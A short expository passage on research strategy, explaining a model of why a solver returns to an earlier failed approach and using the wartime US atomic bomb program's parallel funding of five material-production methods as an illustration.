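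The solver returns to old approaches because, if a second approach also fails, the problem is probably hard and the first may have needed more time. In one of Wu's examples, an approach starts with a 50% chance of being sound, which falls to 20.1% after a period of fruitless work. A fruitless period on a second approach then raises it to 20.8%. That small increase can be enough to make returning to the old approach better than paying for a new one.

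The program to build the atomic bomb shows why it can help to fund several methods at once, and why it is risky to rule one out for good. In May 1942, Scherer recounts, US officials were backing five ways of producing the material for a bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. Their rankings of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but they proved unworkable, and officials cancelled the planned plant eleven months later. The other four methods went into production. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries.
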